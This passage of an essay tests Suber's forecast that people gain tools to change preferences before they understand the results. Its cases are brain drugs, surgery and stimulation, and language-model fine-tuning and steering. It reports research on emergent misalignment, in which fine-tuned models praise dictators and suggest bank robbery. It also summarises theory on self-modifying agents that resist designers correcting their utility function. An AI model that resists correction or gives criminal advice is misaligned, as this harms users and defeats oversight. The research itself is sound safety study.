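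Designers often make an agent try unfamiliar actions so that it learns more about the world, but this exploration usually lowers its expected utility in the meantime. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may therefore modify itself to stop exploring, even though it would then learn less. It would also resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in its utility function.

### Small mistakes that grow

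The theorem about realistic agents requires the agent to choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines agents that fall slightly short of this, still assuming that an agent can modify itself in any way at any time.

One of their agents makes imperfect choices. At the start, the expected value of its plan is at most ε below the best possible. By step t, after many opportunities to rewrite itself, its expected loss from then on can be as large as

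min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

Suppose ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, so the agent can lose at most 10. The bound is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. At step 67 it reaches 10, so the agent may get nothing of value from then on.

The loss can grow so large because the agent initially gives very little weight to the distant future. Losing everything from step 67 onwards is a loss of 10 measured at step 67, but measured at step 1 it is 10 × 0.9^66, or a little less than 0.01. The agent could therefore install a chain of successors that behave perfectly for 66 steps and uselessly forever after, and its plan would still be within 0.01 of the best. Tětek and colleagues use a chain like this to show that agents can do about as badly as the bound allows.

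A more patient agent takes longer to reach this point. If γ is 0.99, the most it can lose is 100, and the bound reaches that figure at step 918.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do so badly. They contrast these agents with imperfect agents that can't rewrite themselves, whose losses don't grow. This contrast holds only if the agents that can't rewrite themselves stay close to the best possible choice in every situation they reach. A fixed policy that included an instruction to give up at step 67 would do the same damage without any rewriting.

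Another of their agents chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs about its environment. If its probabilities for what it will observe next are never wrong by more than 0.01, its loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) = 20 − 2/0.109 ≈ 1.65

This bound starts much higher than the imperfect chooser's, but it stays the same however long the agent runs, while the imperfect chooser's grows and overtakes it at step 50. An agent with wrong beliefs never adopts a successor that it considers worse than itself, and because its beliefs are almost right, that judgment is never very far wrong. An error of 0.01 in the agent's utility function causes an even smaller loss, at most 0.2.

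### Ignorance of the world and ignorance of oneself

Wrong beliefs do only limited damage here, but these are only beliefs about what the agent will observe after acting on the world. Tětek and colleagues assume that these beliefs don't depend on how the agent has modified itself. When the agent evaluates a rewrite, it uses the policy that the rewrite really produces. In effect, they assume that the agent knows exactly what each rewrite will do to it, so the limited damage doesn't show that Suber worried too much about ignorance.

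Suber's narcissistic machine lacked this knowledge. It may have known how people react to violence, but it didn't know that its edit would make it violent. The bound of 1.65 doesn't apply to a machine like that.

A machine's ignorance of itself could still cause imperfect choice in the model, because an imperfect chooser is defined by how much value its plan loses, whatever the reason. Suppose a machine picks a slightly worse rewrite because it has misjudged what the rewrite will do to it. If this mistake reduces the plan's value at the start by no more than 0.01, the machine counts as an imperfect chooser, and its later losses may grow to 10. If the plan loses more than that, even the bound for the first 66 steps no longer applies.

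This gives Suber some support, though Tětek and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. A model that dealt directly with an agent's ignorance of itself might give very different figures.

The two kinds of ignorance may also be hard to separate in a real machine. Tětek and colleagues treat rewriting as a special kind of action, separate from the agent's actions in the world. But a real machine stores its code on hardware that is part of the world, and they acknowledge that this makes it unclear what counts as self-modification. A false belief about a memory chip could be about both the environment and the machine's own mind.

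Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that knew its own reasoning was imperfect would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. In their model, this knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent would have to think about its mistakes with the same imperfect reasoning that produced them.

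## Drugs, surgery and brain stimulation

Doctors have been changing people's preferences for decades, often unintentionally. The results provide a test of Suber's view that manipulating the parts of a brain is easier than understanding the brain.

The relevant facts in each case are what people could do to the brain, what they expected to happen, what happened to the patient's preferences, and when anyone understood why. Some changes surprised everyone, while others became predictable once enough patients had gone through them, even though nobody could explain them. Surprises support Suber more strongly, because a patient who gets a reliable warning knows something about the consequences.

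### Lobotomy

In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began treating severe mental illness by having a surgeon destroy some of the nerve fibres that connect the frontal lobes to the rest of the brain. He believed that his patients' distressing thoughts kept returning because certain connections between nerve cells had become fixed, and that breaking these connections would stop the thoughts. American doctors took up the operation the next year, and it became known as lobotomy.

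Many patients became calmer, but many also became passive and lost interest in their work, their families and the future. Doctors might have foreseen some of this, since they already knew of people whose characters had changed after frontal lobe injuries, but Moniz's theory gave no reason to expect it. By the 1940s surgeons had seen enough patients to predict some loss of drive. They still couldn't say how much a particular patient would lose, or why. Moniz shared a Nobel Prize for the operation in 1949, although nobody had confirmed his theory.

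The surgeons could physically change their patients' preferences, often making a patient want things less desperately, but they could not choose which wants would fade.

### Parkinson's drugs and gambling

Parkinson's disease kills brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical nerve cells use to signal to one another, and patients gradually lose control of their movements. Doctors prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine, to make movement easier. Two of the most common, pramipexole and ropinirole, reached American patients in 1997.

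Some patients then began to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. By 2005 psychiatrists were becoming aware of the problem, but according to NEJM Journal Watch's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, most of the evidence came from single cases or small samples.

In a much larger study, supported by a drug manufacturer, Weintraub and colleagues (2010) interviewed 3,090 patients picked at random from those visiting clinics in the United States and Canada. They found that 13.6 percent had at least one of four disorders: 5.7 percent bought things compulsively, 5.0 percent had a gambling problem, 4.3 percent binged on food and 3.5 percent showed compulsive sexual behaviour. The overall rate was 17.1 percent among patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9 percent among the rest.

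These figures alone don't prove that the drugs caused the compulsions, because patients who take agonists may differ from those who don't. The disease itself might also cause compulsions. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013) compared 143 healthy people with 168 newly diagnosed patients who had not started treatment, and such symptoms were about equally common in the two groups. Doctors have also seen many patients recover from the compulsions after reducing or stopping the drug. Together, these findings are good evidence that the drugs play a large part.

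A single round of interviews may underestimate the danger. NEJM Journal Watch also describes a French study in which researchers interviewed 411 patients every year. Among 260 patients who took an agonist and had no such disorder at the start, the researchers estimated that 52 percent developed one.

The compulsions can take a long time to appear. In another group of patients, 39 percent developed one within four years of follow-up, and the median delay after starting the drug was 23 months. A patient who checked after a year whether the drug had changed what they wanted might have found no change. A machine that gave itself a short trial of a new preference might also miss effects that appear later.

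Patients may not recognise the change even when it happens. Some are too embarrassed to mention it, and others never suspect that their new interest in gambling is connected to a drug they take for stiffness. Relatives often describe the symptoms to doctors differently from the patient.

Doctors can now warn patients about these effects and have some idea who is most at risk. The disorders are more common in patients who are younger, unmarried or smokers, and in those with a personal or family history of gambling or alcohol problems. But Scanferla and Djamshidian (2026) write in *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* that researchers still don't fully understand the mechanism, though it probably involves too much stimulation of the brain's reward circuits.

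Early Parkinson's disease does more damage to brain regions that control movement than to neighbouring regions that deal with reward. One hypothesis is that a dose large enough to help the damaged regions may therefore be an overdose for the healthy ones. If so, the same doses that restored patients' movement also changed their desires, and for years doctors saw only the effect on movement.

### Mr. B. and Johnny Cash

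*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., a patient in Amsterdam who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. His symptoms scored 33 out of 40, and neither drugs nor therapy had helped enough. In December 2006, surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that helps process rewards. A stimulator in his chest sent electrical pulses to the electrodes.

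His anxiety and obsessions declined within six weeks. His doctors then added behavioural therapy, and within six months his score had fallen to 8, which counts as mild. He felt so calm and confident that he began to call himself "Mr. B. II". His doctors had hoped for this kind of change.

Brain stimulation unintentionally changed Mr. B.'s taste in music. He had never been a great music lover, and for decades he had listened to Dutch songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years, without tiring of it. But whenever the stimulator's batteries ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

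The return of his old taste is the best evidence that the stimulation caused the new one. But it comes from only one man, and nobody tested him in a way that kept him from knowing whether the stimulator was on. Mantione and colleagues consider several explanations. The stimulation may have made him more sensitive to rewards in general, or changed how his brain responded to rhythm and pitch. His new confidence may also have drawn him to Cash, since the songs made him feel like the hero of a film. They doubt that he had acquired another obsession, because he listened for pleasure and felt no distress when he couldn't listen.

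None of these explanations would have let a surgeon predict that Mr. B. would come to love Johnny Cash. Once the pattern was clear, though, somebody could have switched the stimulator off to bring back his preference for the Rolling Stones, or on to bring back his preference for Cash. This narrow ability was discovered by accident and came with almost no understanding, and it would not have helped Mr. B. if he had wanted to love Mozart.

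### Semaglutide and the desire to drink

Semaglutide imitates GLP-1, a hormone that helps control blood sugar and appetite. American regulators approved it for diabetes in 2017 and for obesity in 2021. As more people took it, some reported also losing much of their desire for alcohol.

These reports were less surprising than Mr. B.'s new taste. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* that researchers already had substantial evidence that drugs of this type reduce drinking in animals. It is hard to say whether the animal findings or the human reports came first, because the answer depends on the drug. The paper cites, among other work, a 2011 conference poster about drinkers taking liraglutide, an older drug of the same type, and a 2013 study of a similar drug in rodents. Either way, some researchers had grounds to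 expect the effect before semaglutide went on sale, while a patient who took it to control her diabetes probably would not have known about it.

Hendershot and colleagues gave 48 adults with alcohol use disorder weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. They excluded anyone who was trying to drink less. Before treatment and again near the end, they offered participants their favourite drink in a laboratory. Participants could earn money by delaying the first drink for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they liked.

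The analysis of how much people drank in the laboratory covered only 25 participants, partly because some chose not to drink. Participants on semaglutide drank less and had lower peak levels of alcohol in their breath. The drug did not clearly change how long people delayed drinking.

In everyday life, people on semaglutide reported less craving and had fewer drinks on the days they drank, and their heavy drinking days became rarer over time. But they drank on about as many days as the placebo group, and their average number of drinks per calendar day was not significantly lower. Among the trial's 13 smokers, those on semaglutide also cut down more on cigarettes.

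*Associations of semaglutide with incidence and recurrence of alcohol use disorder* found a link in the same direction in the medical records of 83,825 patients with obesity. Those who took semaglutide had a 50 to 56 percent lower risk of developing alcohol use disorder, or of relapsing, than those who took other weight-loss drugs. Doctors did not assign the drugs at random, so other differences between the patients may explain some of the gap.

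As of May 2026, researchers had published only three randomised trials of GLP-1 drugs for alcohol use disorder, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*. In the first, 127 people seeking treatment received weekly injections of exenatide or a placebo for 26 weeks, and only 58 finished. Exenatide did not reduce drinking overall, though it may have helped participants with obesity. *GLP‐1 at the Metabolic–Cognitive Interface* reports that people who took dulaglutide drank less than those on a placebo. More results should follow, as *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* lists a completed trial of semaglutide tablets with 135 participants and another that uses injections of up to 2.4 milligrams, almost five times the dose Hendershot and colleagues were testing when they measured drinking in the laboratory.

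The effect on alcohol craving is therefore becoming predictable, but only roughly, and it doesn't depend on the drinker wanting it. Suber's alcoholic machine had to want to lose its craving and then work out which code to change. The drug in Hendershot's trial weakened people's craving even though they had no plans to drink less.

### Are these tools too crude to count?

The LessWrong commenter could object that these cases don't test Suber's forecast. Suber predicted that *precise* tools would arrive before the knowledge of how to use them, but cutting the frontal lobes and flooding the brain with a drug are both imprecise. The commenter already accepts that people can change their preferences in a "very crude sense" without understanding the results.

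This objection works well for lobotomy. It shows that people can manipulate a brain without understanding it, which is one of Suber's premises, but the commenter can accept that. Mr. B.'s electrodes were much finer than a surgeon's knife, but they still stimulated a great many cells at once.

The objection is weaker against the Parkinson's drugs, because agonists such as pramipexole act selectively on certain receptors even though they spread throughout the brain. Compared with levodopa, an older drug that the brain turns into dopamine, they act more strongly on D3 receptors, which are concentrated in regions that deal with reward. In Weintraub's study, 14 percent of patients who took an agonist without levodopa had a compulsive disorder, against 7 percent of those who took only levodopa. The more chemically selective drugs therefore seem to have caused more of the unwanted changes.

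A drug's selectivity is still a long way from Suber's "perfect precision". Experiments on rats have come closer.

### The rats and the electric rod

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used a virus to make nerve cells sensitive to light in the central amygdala of rats, a small region involved in both fear and desire. They could then shine a laser through an optical fibre whenever they chose, exciting the cells within about 0.2 millimetres of the fibre's tip.

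They put each rat in a chamber with a metal rod that gave a shock when touched. The laser came on whenever the rat was within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats, whose cells did not respond to light, touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could. Many kicked bedding over it, as rats do with things that threaten them.

The light-sensitive rats kept going back to the rod. On average they took five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They sniffed the rod and chewed it, which gave them shocks in the mouth. When the researchers put a barrier in the way, the rats climbed over it. They even poked their noses into a hole again and again to hear a sound they had heard near the rod.

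The shocks still seemed to hurt, as the rats flinched at each one just as the control rats did. When the researchers left the laser off, seven of eight rats cut their visits to the rod by more than half, and they began to bury it. They had pursued something they apparently still found painful, rather like Suber's machine that can't stop bringing on the migraines it hates.

Liking the light does not seem to explain why the rats put up with the shocks. Only 7 of 29 rats worked reliably for the light when it came by itself, and the rats showed no special interest in a rod that came with the light but gave no shocks.

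The researchers could attach the same attraction to other things, and so choose what a rat would pursue. In another experiment, rats chose between sugar and cocaine, and they took almost nothing but whichever one came with the light. They picked that reward 87 percent of the time, while control rats picked it about half the time.

The light did not always attract rats to what it was paired with, however. When Warlow and colleagues paired it with a foot shock the rats could not escape, the rats became *more* fearful of the sound that came before the shock. Someone who knew only that the light made rats want sugar and cocaine could hardly have predicted its effect with either kind of shock. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the effects may have differed because the rats could avoid the rod but not the foot shock, or because the foot shock was stronger, but they leave the question to later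 research.

### A sharper tool

The virus in that experiment affected most kinds of nerve cell in the central amygdala, so the commenter might say that even this method was imprecise. In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) targeted one type of cell at a time. Exciting only the cells with D1 dopamine receptors was enough to produce the attraction. These rats took about 14 shocks a day, compared with fewer than 2 for control rats. When either of two other cell types was excited instead, the rats avoided the rod.

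Nguyen and Berridge could also turn the attraction off and on. On the fourth day they left the laser off, and the rats with excited D1 cells took only about two shocks. On the fifth day they switched it on again, and the number rose to between 11 and 12.

The laser came on two centimetres from the rod, so a rat could have enjoyed the light without any pain by stopping just short of the rod, but none did. The shocks seem to have added to the rod's appeal when they should have reduced it. One tentative explanation is that the brain's own response to something strongly pleasant or unpleasant combines with the artificial stimulation to create desire.

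It isn't clear exactly what the rats wanted. Warlow and colleagues noticed that the rats sometimes held a paw back from the rod, as if to avoid a shock, and then got too close. The rats may have wanted the rod without wanting to be hurt. An experimenter could reliably produce the behaviour without knowing exactly which preference caused it.

With the sharper tool, Nguyen and Berridge found which cells were sufficient to produce the rats' behaviour, but they were still looking for the reason. If precision brought understanding with it, the behaviour should have become much less mysterious. The experiment does differ from Suber's forecast. The commenter could fairly reply that the experimenters already knew a good deal about the amygdala, and that their tool still excited many cells at a time, which is far less precise than editing one character of code. The rats also didn't choose the change,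 so nobody was rewriting their own preferences.

### Leptin, where the knowledge came first

The commenter's best case from medicine is the treatment of children born without leptin. Fat cells make this hormone, and its level in the blood signals to the brain how much fat the body has stored. According to *One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency*, leptin acts in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, where it excites nerve cells that reduce appetite and quiets others that increase it. When a person loses fat, their leptin falls and they become hungrier. A child with no leptin constantly gets the starvation signal, however much fat they have.

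Scientists identified the leptin gene in 1994. Mice that can't make leptin become extremely fat, and giving them the hormone makes them eat less and use more energy. In 1997 doctors reported on two young cousins with a fault in the same gene. The children had no detectable leptin in their blood, ate enormous amounts and were severely obese.

The doctors therefore had strong reason to expect that leptin would reduce the children's hunger, and they knew roughly where in the brain it would act. *Effects of recombinant leptin therapy in a child with congenital leptin deficiency* (Farooqi, Jebb and Langmack, 1999) describes the first of the cousins to receive it. After a year of injections, the child was much less hungry and had lost a lot of fat.

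In a later paper, *Beneficial effects of leptin on obesity, T cell hyporesponsiveness, and neuroendocrine/metabolic dysfunction*, Farooqi, Matarese and colleagues followed three such children for up to four years. They measured appetite by letting the children eat as much as they liked at a test meal before treatment and again two months into it. The children's appetites fell, and the improvement lasted.

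Doctors predicted this change in preference, for the right reason, before they made it. They also knew where leptin was unlikely to help. People with obesity usually have more leptin in their blood than thin people do, so they don't lack it. A doctor who knew only that leptin injections had cured one hungry child might have given them to everybody. The commenter could say that using leptin with this understanding is real control over a preference.

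Leptin gave the doctors control over only one preference, though, and in only one direction. They restored an ordinary appetite in children who lacked the hormone, but they could not have used it to make a child prefer vegetables to sweets. Leptin also raised the children's thyroid hormones, helped them to enter puberty at a suitable age and strengthened their immune systems. Some of this was foreseeable, since leptin also restores fertility in mice that lack it. *Leptin Replacement Improves Cognitive Development* later reported a cognitive benefit as well. All these side effects were welcome, but a doctor could predict the change in appetite without knowing all of them.

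The doctors also owed much of their confidence to trial and error on mice, which served much the same purpose as the back-up copy on which Suber's machine could test an edit. For the children, the knowledge came before the treatment, partly because researchers had already tried the treatment, before they knew its effects, on animals whose suffering counted for less.

### Predicting a change before making it

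Some neuroscientists hope to make it routine to test brain stimulation on a computer model before trying it on a person. *Brain-State Transitions, Responsibility, and Personal Identity* (Rainey, Olaciregui Dague and Crisp, 2022) discusses a proposal by Morten Kringelbach and Gustavo Deco to model a whole brain and search the model for a stimulus that would move the brain from its present state to a chosen one. Researchers have had some success in shifting a simulated brain between sleep and waking, though sending it to sleep was harder than waking it. Nobody had begun trials in people when the paper was written.

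If this worked for preferences, it would be close to what the commenter had in mind, since the tool would be useless without the model. Rainey and colleagues think the target would be hard to choose. Sleep has recognisable electrical patterns, but there may be no single pattern for calm, grief or happiness. Neither brain scans nor people's descriptions of how they feel settle which brain state they are in.

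They imagine a woman called Diana, who admires her friend Eddie's taste and uses a device to make herself like what he likes. Diana can say in a sentence what she wants, but to find the right setting, somebody would have to know what in her brain would amount to sharing Eddie's taste, and whether that meant liking his present favourites or whatever he came to like next. Even if the model predicted the effect of every stimulus perfectly, it would not provide this information.

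### Comparing the dates

The cases differ in how soon people learned about the effect on preferences, and in how well they can now explain it:

| Intervention | First use | Main effect expected | When people learned of the effect on preferences | Explanation of that effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobotomy | 1935 | Relief from distressing thoughts | Within a few years | Partial |
| Pramipexole and ropinirole | 1997, in the US | Easier movement | By 2005, with a large study in 2010 | Still partial in 2026 |
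| Mr. B.'s brain stimulation | 2006 | Fewer obsessions and compulsions | About six months later | Several guesses |
| Semaglutide | 2017, for diabetes | Lower blood sugar | Animal evidence from similar drugs came earlier; trial in drinkers in 2025 | Partial |
| Light in the rats' amygdala | Rod experiment published in 2020 | Stronger pursuit of rewards, from earlier studies | During the experiments | Partial |
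| Leptin for children without it | Results published in 1999 | Less hunger | Before treatment, from mice | Mostly known beforehand |

Pramipexole, ropinirole and Mr. B.'s electrodes fit Suber's order best, because doctors found out about the new desires only after using these treatments. Leptin fits the commenter's order. Semaglutide falls between the two, because some people had the relevant knowledge but others, including most of those taking the drug, did not.

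The number of rows where ability came first doesn't show that it usually does, because these are well-known cases, and several are well known because they were surprising. Doctors write reports about a man who suddenly loves Johnny Cash, but not about the many patients whose taste in music stays the same. Suppose that out of 1,000 treatments, 50 changed preferences in unexpected ways and 950 had only the expected effects. If doctors wrote up 95 percent of the surprises and 5 percent of the rest, there would be an average of 47.5 reports of each, and a reader would think that surprises happened half the time.

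There may also be a bias in the other direction. Apart from those who experiment on themselves, people normally get these tools from doctors, and regulators require tests in animals and then in volunteers before a new drug goes on sale. In medicine, knowledge of the effects often comes first because rules require it, much as Schmidhuber's machine must find a proof before it rewrites its code. The rules did not catch the gambling in time, but they must have kept many other drugs with unwanted effects from reaching patients.

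To find out how often each order occurs, researchers would have to list every treatment acting on the brain that came into use in a given period, record what its developers had predicted about patients' preferences, and then ask all the patients, for several years, what they wanted.

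## Retraining and editing language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, resemble the machines Suber had in mind more closely than brains do. Anyone with a copy of a model's file can read and precisely change any part of it. Suber predicted that machines would have tools this precise before anyone, including the machines, understood what the changes would do.

The file consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that determine how the model responds to text. A model usually has billions of them, and nobody writes them by hand. A training program adjusts them little by little until the model is good at predicting text. Developers can then change the finished model in two main ways:

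- Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, such as questions with answers. It adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to give answers like those.
- Steering leaves the parameters alone. While a model processes text it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A fixed pattern of increases and decreases in these numbers is called a direction, and adding the right direction can make the model's answers more flattering, for example.

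Developers make nearly all of these changes on their own initiative, so few count as self-modification in Suber's sense. The changes mostly show how much the people who modify a mind know about the results. The tests also record only what models write. Whether a model wants anything is debatable, but a steady tendency to recommend crime over honest work is at least similar to a preference.

### Insecure code

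In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which later appeared in *Nature*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each followed by code with a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

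In one control, the team used the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security course. The broad change largely disappeared. The code alone therefore can't have caused it, and the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect. They explain that it was surprising because people would describe the training as teaching a model to write insecure code, and nothing in that description suggests the model would become generally evil. Training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects had similar results, but training on good advice or secure code did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi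 scheme and counterfeiting.

This is much like what happened to Suber's narcissistic machine. The developers got the narrow change they had trained for, along with a much larger one they hadn't foreseen. A quick check might have missed the larger change, because such a model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes.

In fine-tuning, a developer chooses the examples, and the training program then changes a great many parameters that the developer never looks at. The LessWrong commenter could object, correctly, that this is not a precise way to change a preference. But Suber's forecast was about exactly this situation. The developers could have listed the exact value of every parameter before and after training and still not have known that the model would recommend robbing a bank.

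Even the control result may not hold for other models. Nadaf repeated the comparison on a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model. Between 1.8 and 5.2 percent of its answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and between 4.5 and 8.0 percent after training on the educational version. A developer who had concluded from GPT-4o that the educational version was safe would have been wrong about this model.

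### Knowing where to make the change

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the best way to change a fact in a language model is to find where the model stores it and make the change there.

A language model works in layers, each of which passes its results, called activations, to the next. To locate a fact, Hase and colleagues used a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model normally gave "Seattle" a probability of 92 percent, but this fell to 0.1 percent when the researchers scrambled the name of the building. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers where this made "Seattle" likely again seemed to carry the fact.

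They also used an editing method called ROME, which rewrites parameters in a single layer so that the model gives a false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They compared the two methods on 652 facts in GPT-J. Edits worked almost perfectly in every layer they tried except the last, including layers where the fact didn't seem to be. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in how well an edit worked. Adding the fact's apparent location raised this only to 94.8 percent.

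Hase and colleagues could therefore change a chosen fact reliably, even though their best estimate of where the model stored its facts did not help them decide where to edit. They also concluded that understanding how a model works may not always show how to change it. Both points count against the commenter's boldest claim, that the ability and the understanding are the same thing. However, replacing one fact is a much smaller change than replacing a preference, and Hase and colleagues warn that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

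More recent work on character traits has found that location can matter. Nadaf had a model read the same answers twice, once after instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once after instructions describing the speaker as careful. Nadaf used the difference between the two sets of activations to identify a few directions, which were similar across four unrelated subjects. Training on bad data made 27.7 percent of the model's answers misaligned, but none were misaligned when Nadaf blocked those directions in the activations throughout training. Adding the directions to a model that had received no bad training made as many as 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

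However, blocking the same directions in the parameter updates had no effect, and editing the parameters after training didn't remove the tendency. The successful method also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so a developer couldn't use it to keep the part of the change they might want and prevent the rest.

Wang and colleagues used a program that sorts a model's activations into millions of "features", each with its own direction, and looked for those that became more active after bad training. The one they called the "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the retrained versions. Its activity could sometimes be used to detect misalignment before the ordinary tests did. They also found that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse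 the effect of the insecure code.

Such a dial gives developers some ability to make targeted changes, which they gained by learning which features mattered. This fits the commenter's weaker claim that control requires knowledge. But a single dial for misalignment may be too simple. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models with similar overall rates of misalignment can behave badly in different ways, and a low overall rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. A developer who brought the overall rate back down might not have restored the model's original character.

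Knowing what a feature responds to doesn't reveal what training will do to it, either. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered one feature at a time and got misaligned answers from a model up to 62 percent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that had this effect, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these stories didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers that the researchers generated from the same material did.

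### Forecasts before training

A famous surprise like the insecure code result is weak evidence of how often training has unexpected effects. As with the drugs and brain implants, researchers also need to record the cases where training had no unexpected effects.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, did this with 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. For each combination, a forecaster sees a sample of the data and a description of the model, and estimates the probability that training will make the behaviour clearly more common. The researchers then compare the forecasts with what happened. The behaviour became clearly more common in about 22 percent of the 426 test cases. (This is not the rate for ordinary training, because the researchers designed many of the data sets to cause trouble.)

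They scored the forecasters by how often a randomly chosen case in which the behaviour increased got a higher forecast than one in which it didn't. A forecaster that guesses scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1. Leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The best system scored 0.80. It combined four pieces of information:

- how often that kind of behaviour had increased in earlier experiments
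- how consistently the data encouraged it
- how strongly the data encouraged bad behaviour of any kind
- how often the model already behaved that way

None of this requires much understanding of how the model works inside. The system's knowledge is roughly that of a doctor who has read a drug's label and seen many patients take it. A score of 0.80 still leaves many mistakes, and Chen and colleagues say forecasts need to improve before developers can rely on them. They measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how well the results apply to open conversation.

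The experiment also comes unusually close to the original question, because Chen and colleagues asked models to forecast how training would change them. The models scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues caution that these models were weaker than the other forecasters, so they may have been bad at forecasting in general. If the models had any special insight into how they would change, it wasn't enough to make up for that weakness.

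Other forecasts use the model's activations. *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced a way to find the direction in those activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery, and to measure how far a set of training answers lies along it compared with the model's own answers. Researchers can use the difference to forecast, before any training, how the model's character will shift. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) suggests why such forecasts are possible. Directions that researchers found early in a model's initial, general training could still steer the finished model. Later training therefore seems to strengthen or weaken existing traits, which should be easier to predict than the creation of new ones.

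Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to predict which questions a model would answer badly after training. The activations each question produced before training accounted for between 20 and 50 percent of the variation in the later scores. The researchers also trained models on real answers from a chemistry forum, some on the most popular answers and others on the least popular. Surprisingly, even the popular answers caused some misalignment, though less than the unpopular ones.

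### How far a change spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a regular connection between the change that developers train for and the change that spreads to other subjects. They gave five models unsafe medical advice to learn from, for example, and then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about medicine and about home repairs. The two rates roughly followed this rule:

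Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The numbers α and β depend on the pair of subjects. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. If half of a model's medical advice is unsafe, the rule predicts that about 31 percent of its advice on home repairs will be unsafe. If 84 percent of its medical advice is unsafe, the prediction rises to about 54 percent.

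Much the same line fitted models from different companies, so Mukherjee and colleagues could estimate it from four models and apply it to the fifth. These predictions typically accounted for 67 percent of the variation in unsafe advice and 94 percent of the variation in excessive flattery. Exceptions included one model whose unsafe behavior spread from sports to medicine much less than the others' did.

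A developer can use this rule only after training the model and testing it on medical questions, so it predicts only how far a change has already spread. It still shows that the spread is less mysterious than it looked in 2025, though nobody has fully explained why the line is the same for different models.

The researchers also found that they could change the slope by choosing which layers to train. A model trained only in its last three layers could still learn to give unsafe medical advice, but less of the habit spread to other subjects. For medicine and home repairs, β was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. Ordinary adjustments, such as training for longer or limiting the size of the changes, mostly moved models along the same line. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference, so a developer who expected the result for unsafe advice to hold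 there would have been wrong.

More information doesn't always improve a forecast. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), AI models predicted how far a measure of error would fall during the rest of a training run. In one run the error was 0.625 when the forecast began and 0.526 at the end. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, predicted 0.535 from the earlier errors alone. Given the full details of the run, including that the model being trained would go through its data ten times, it predicted 0.210. When explaining its forecasts for such runs, it usually mentioned that models memorise data they see repeatedly, which is true, but it greatly overestimated the effect. The same details improved the forecast of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.589 to 0.529.

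Some methods predict the effects of training by starting it. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses a description of the training data and measurements from a short trial run to predict how well a model will perform after full training. On more than 1,300 runs of one model, it did better than the alternatives tested. Although it predicts skill rather than character, it resembles Suber's idea of trying an edit on a back-up copy, except that the trial can stop early.

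### What models can report about themselves

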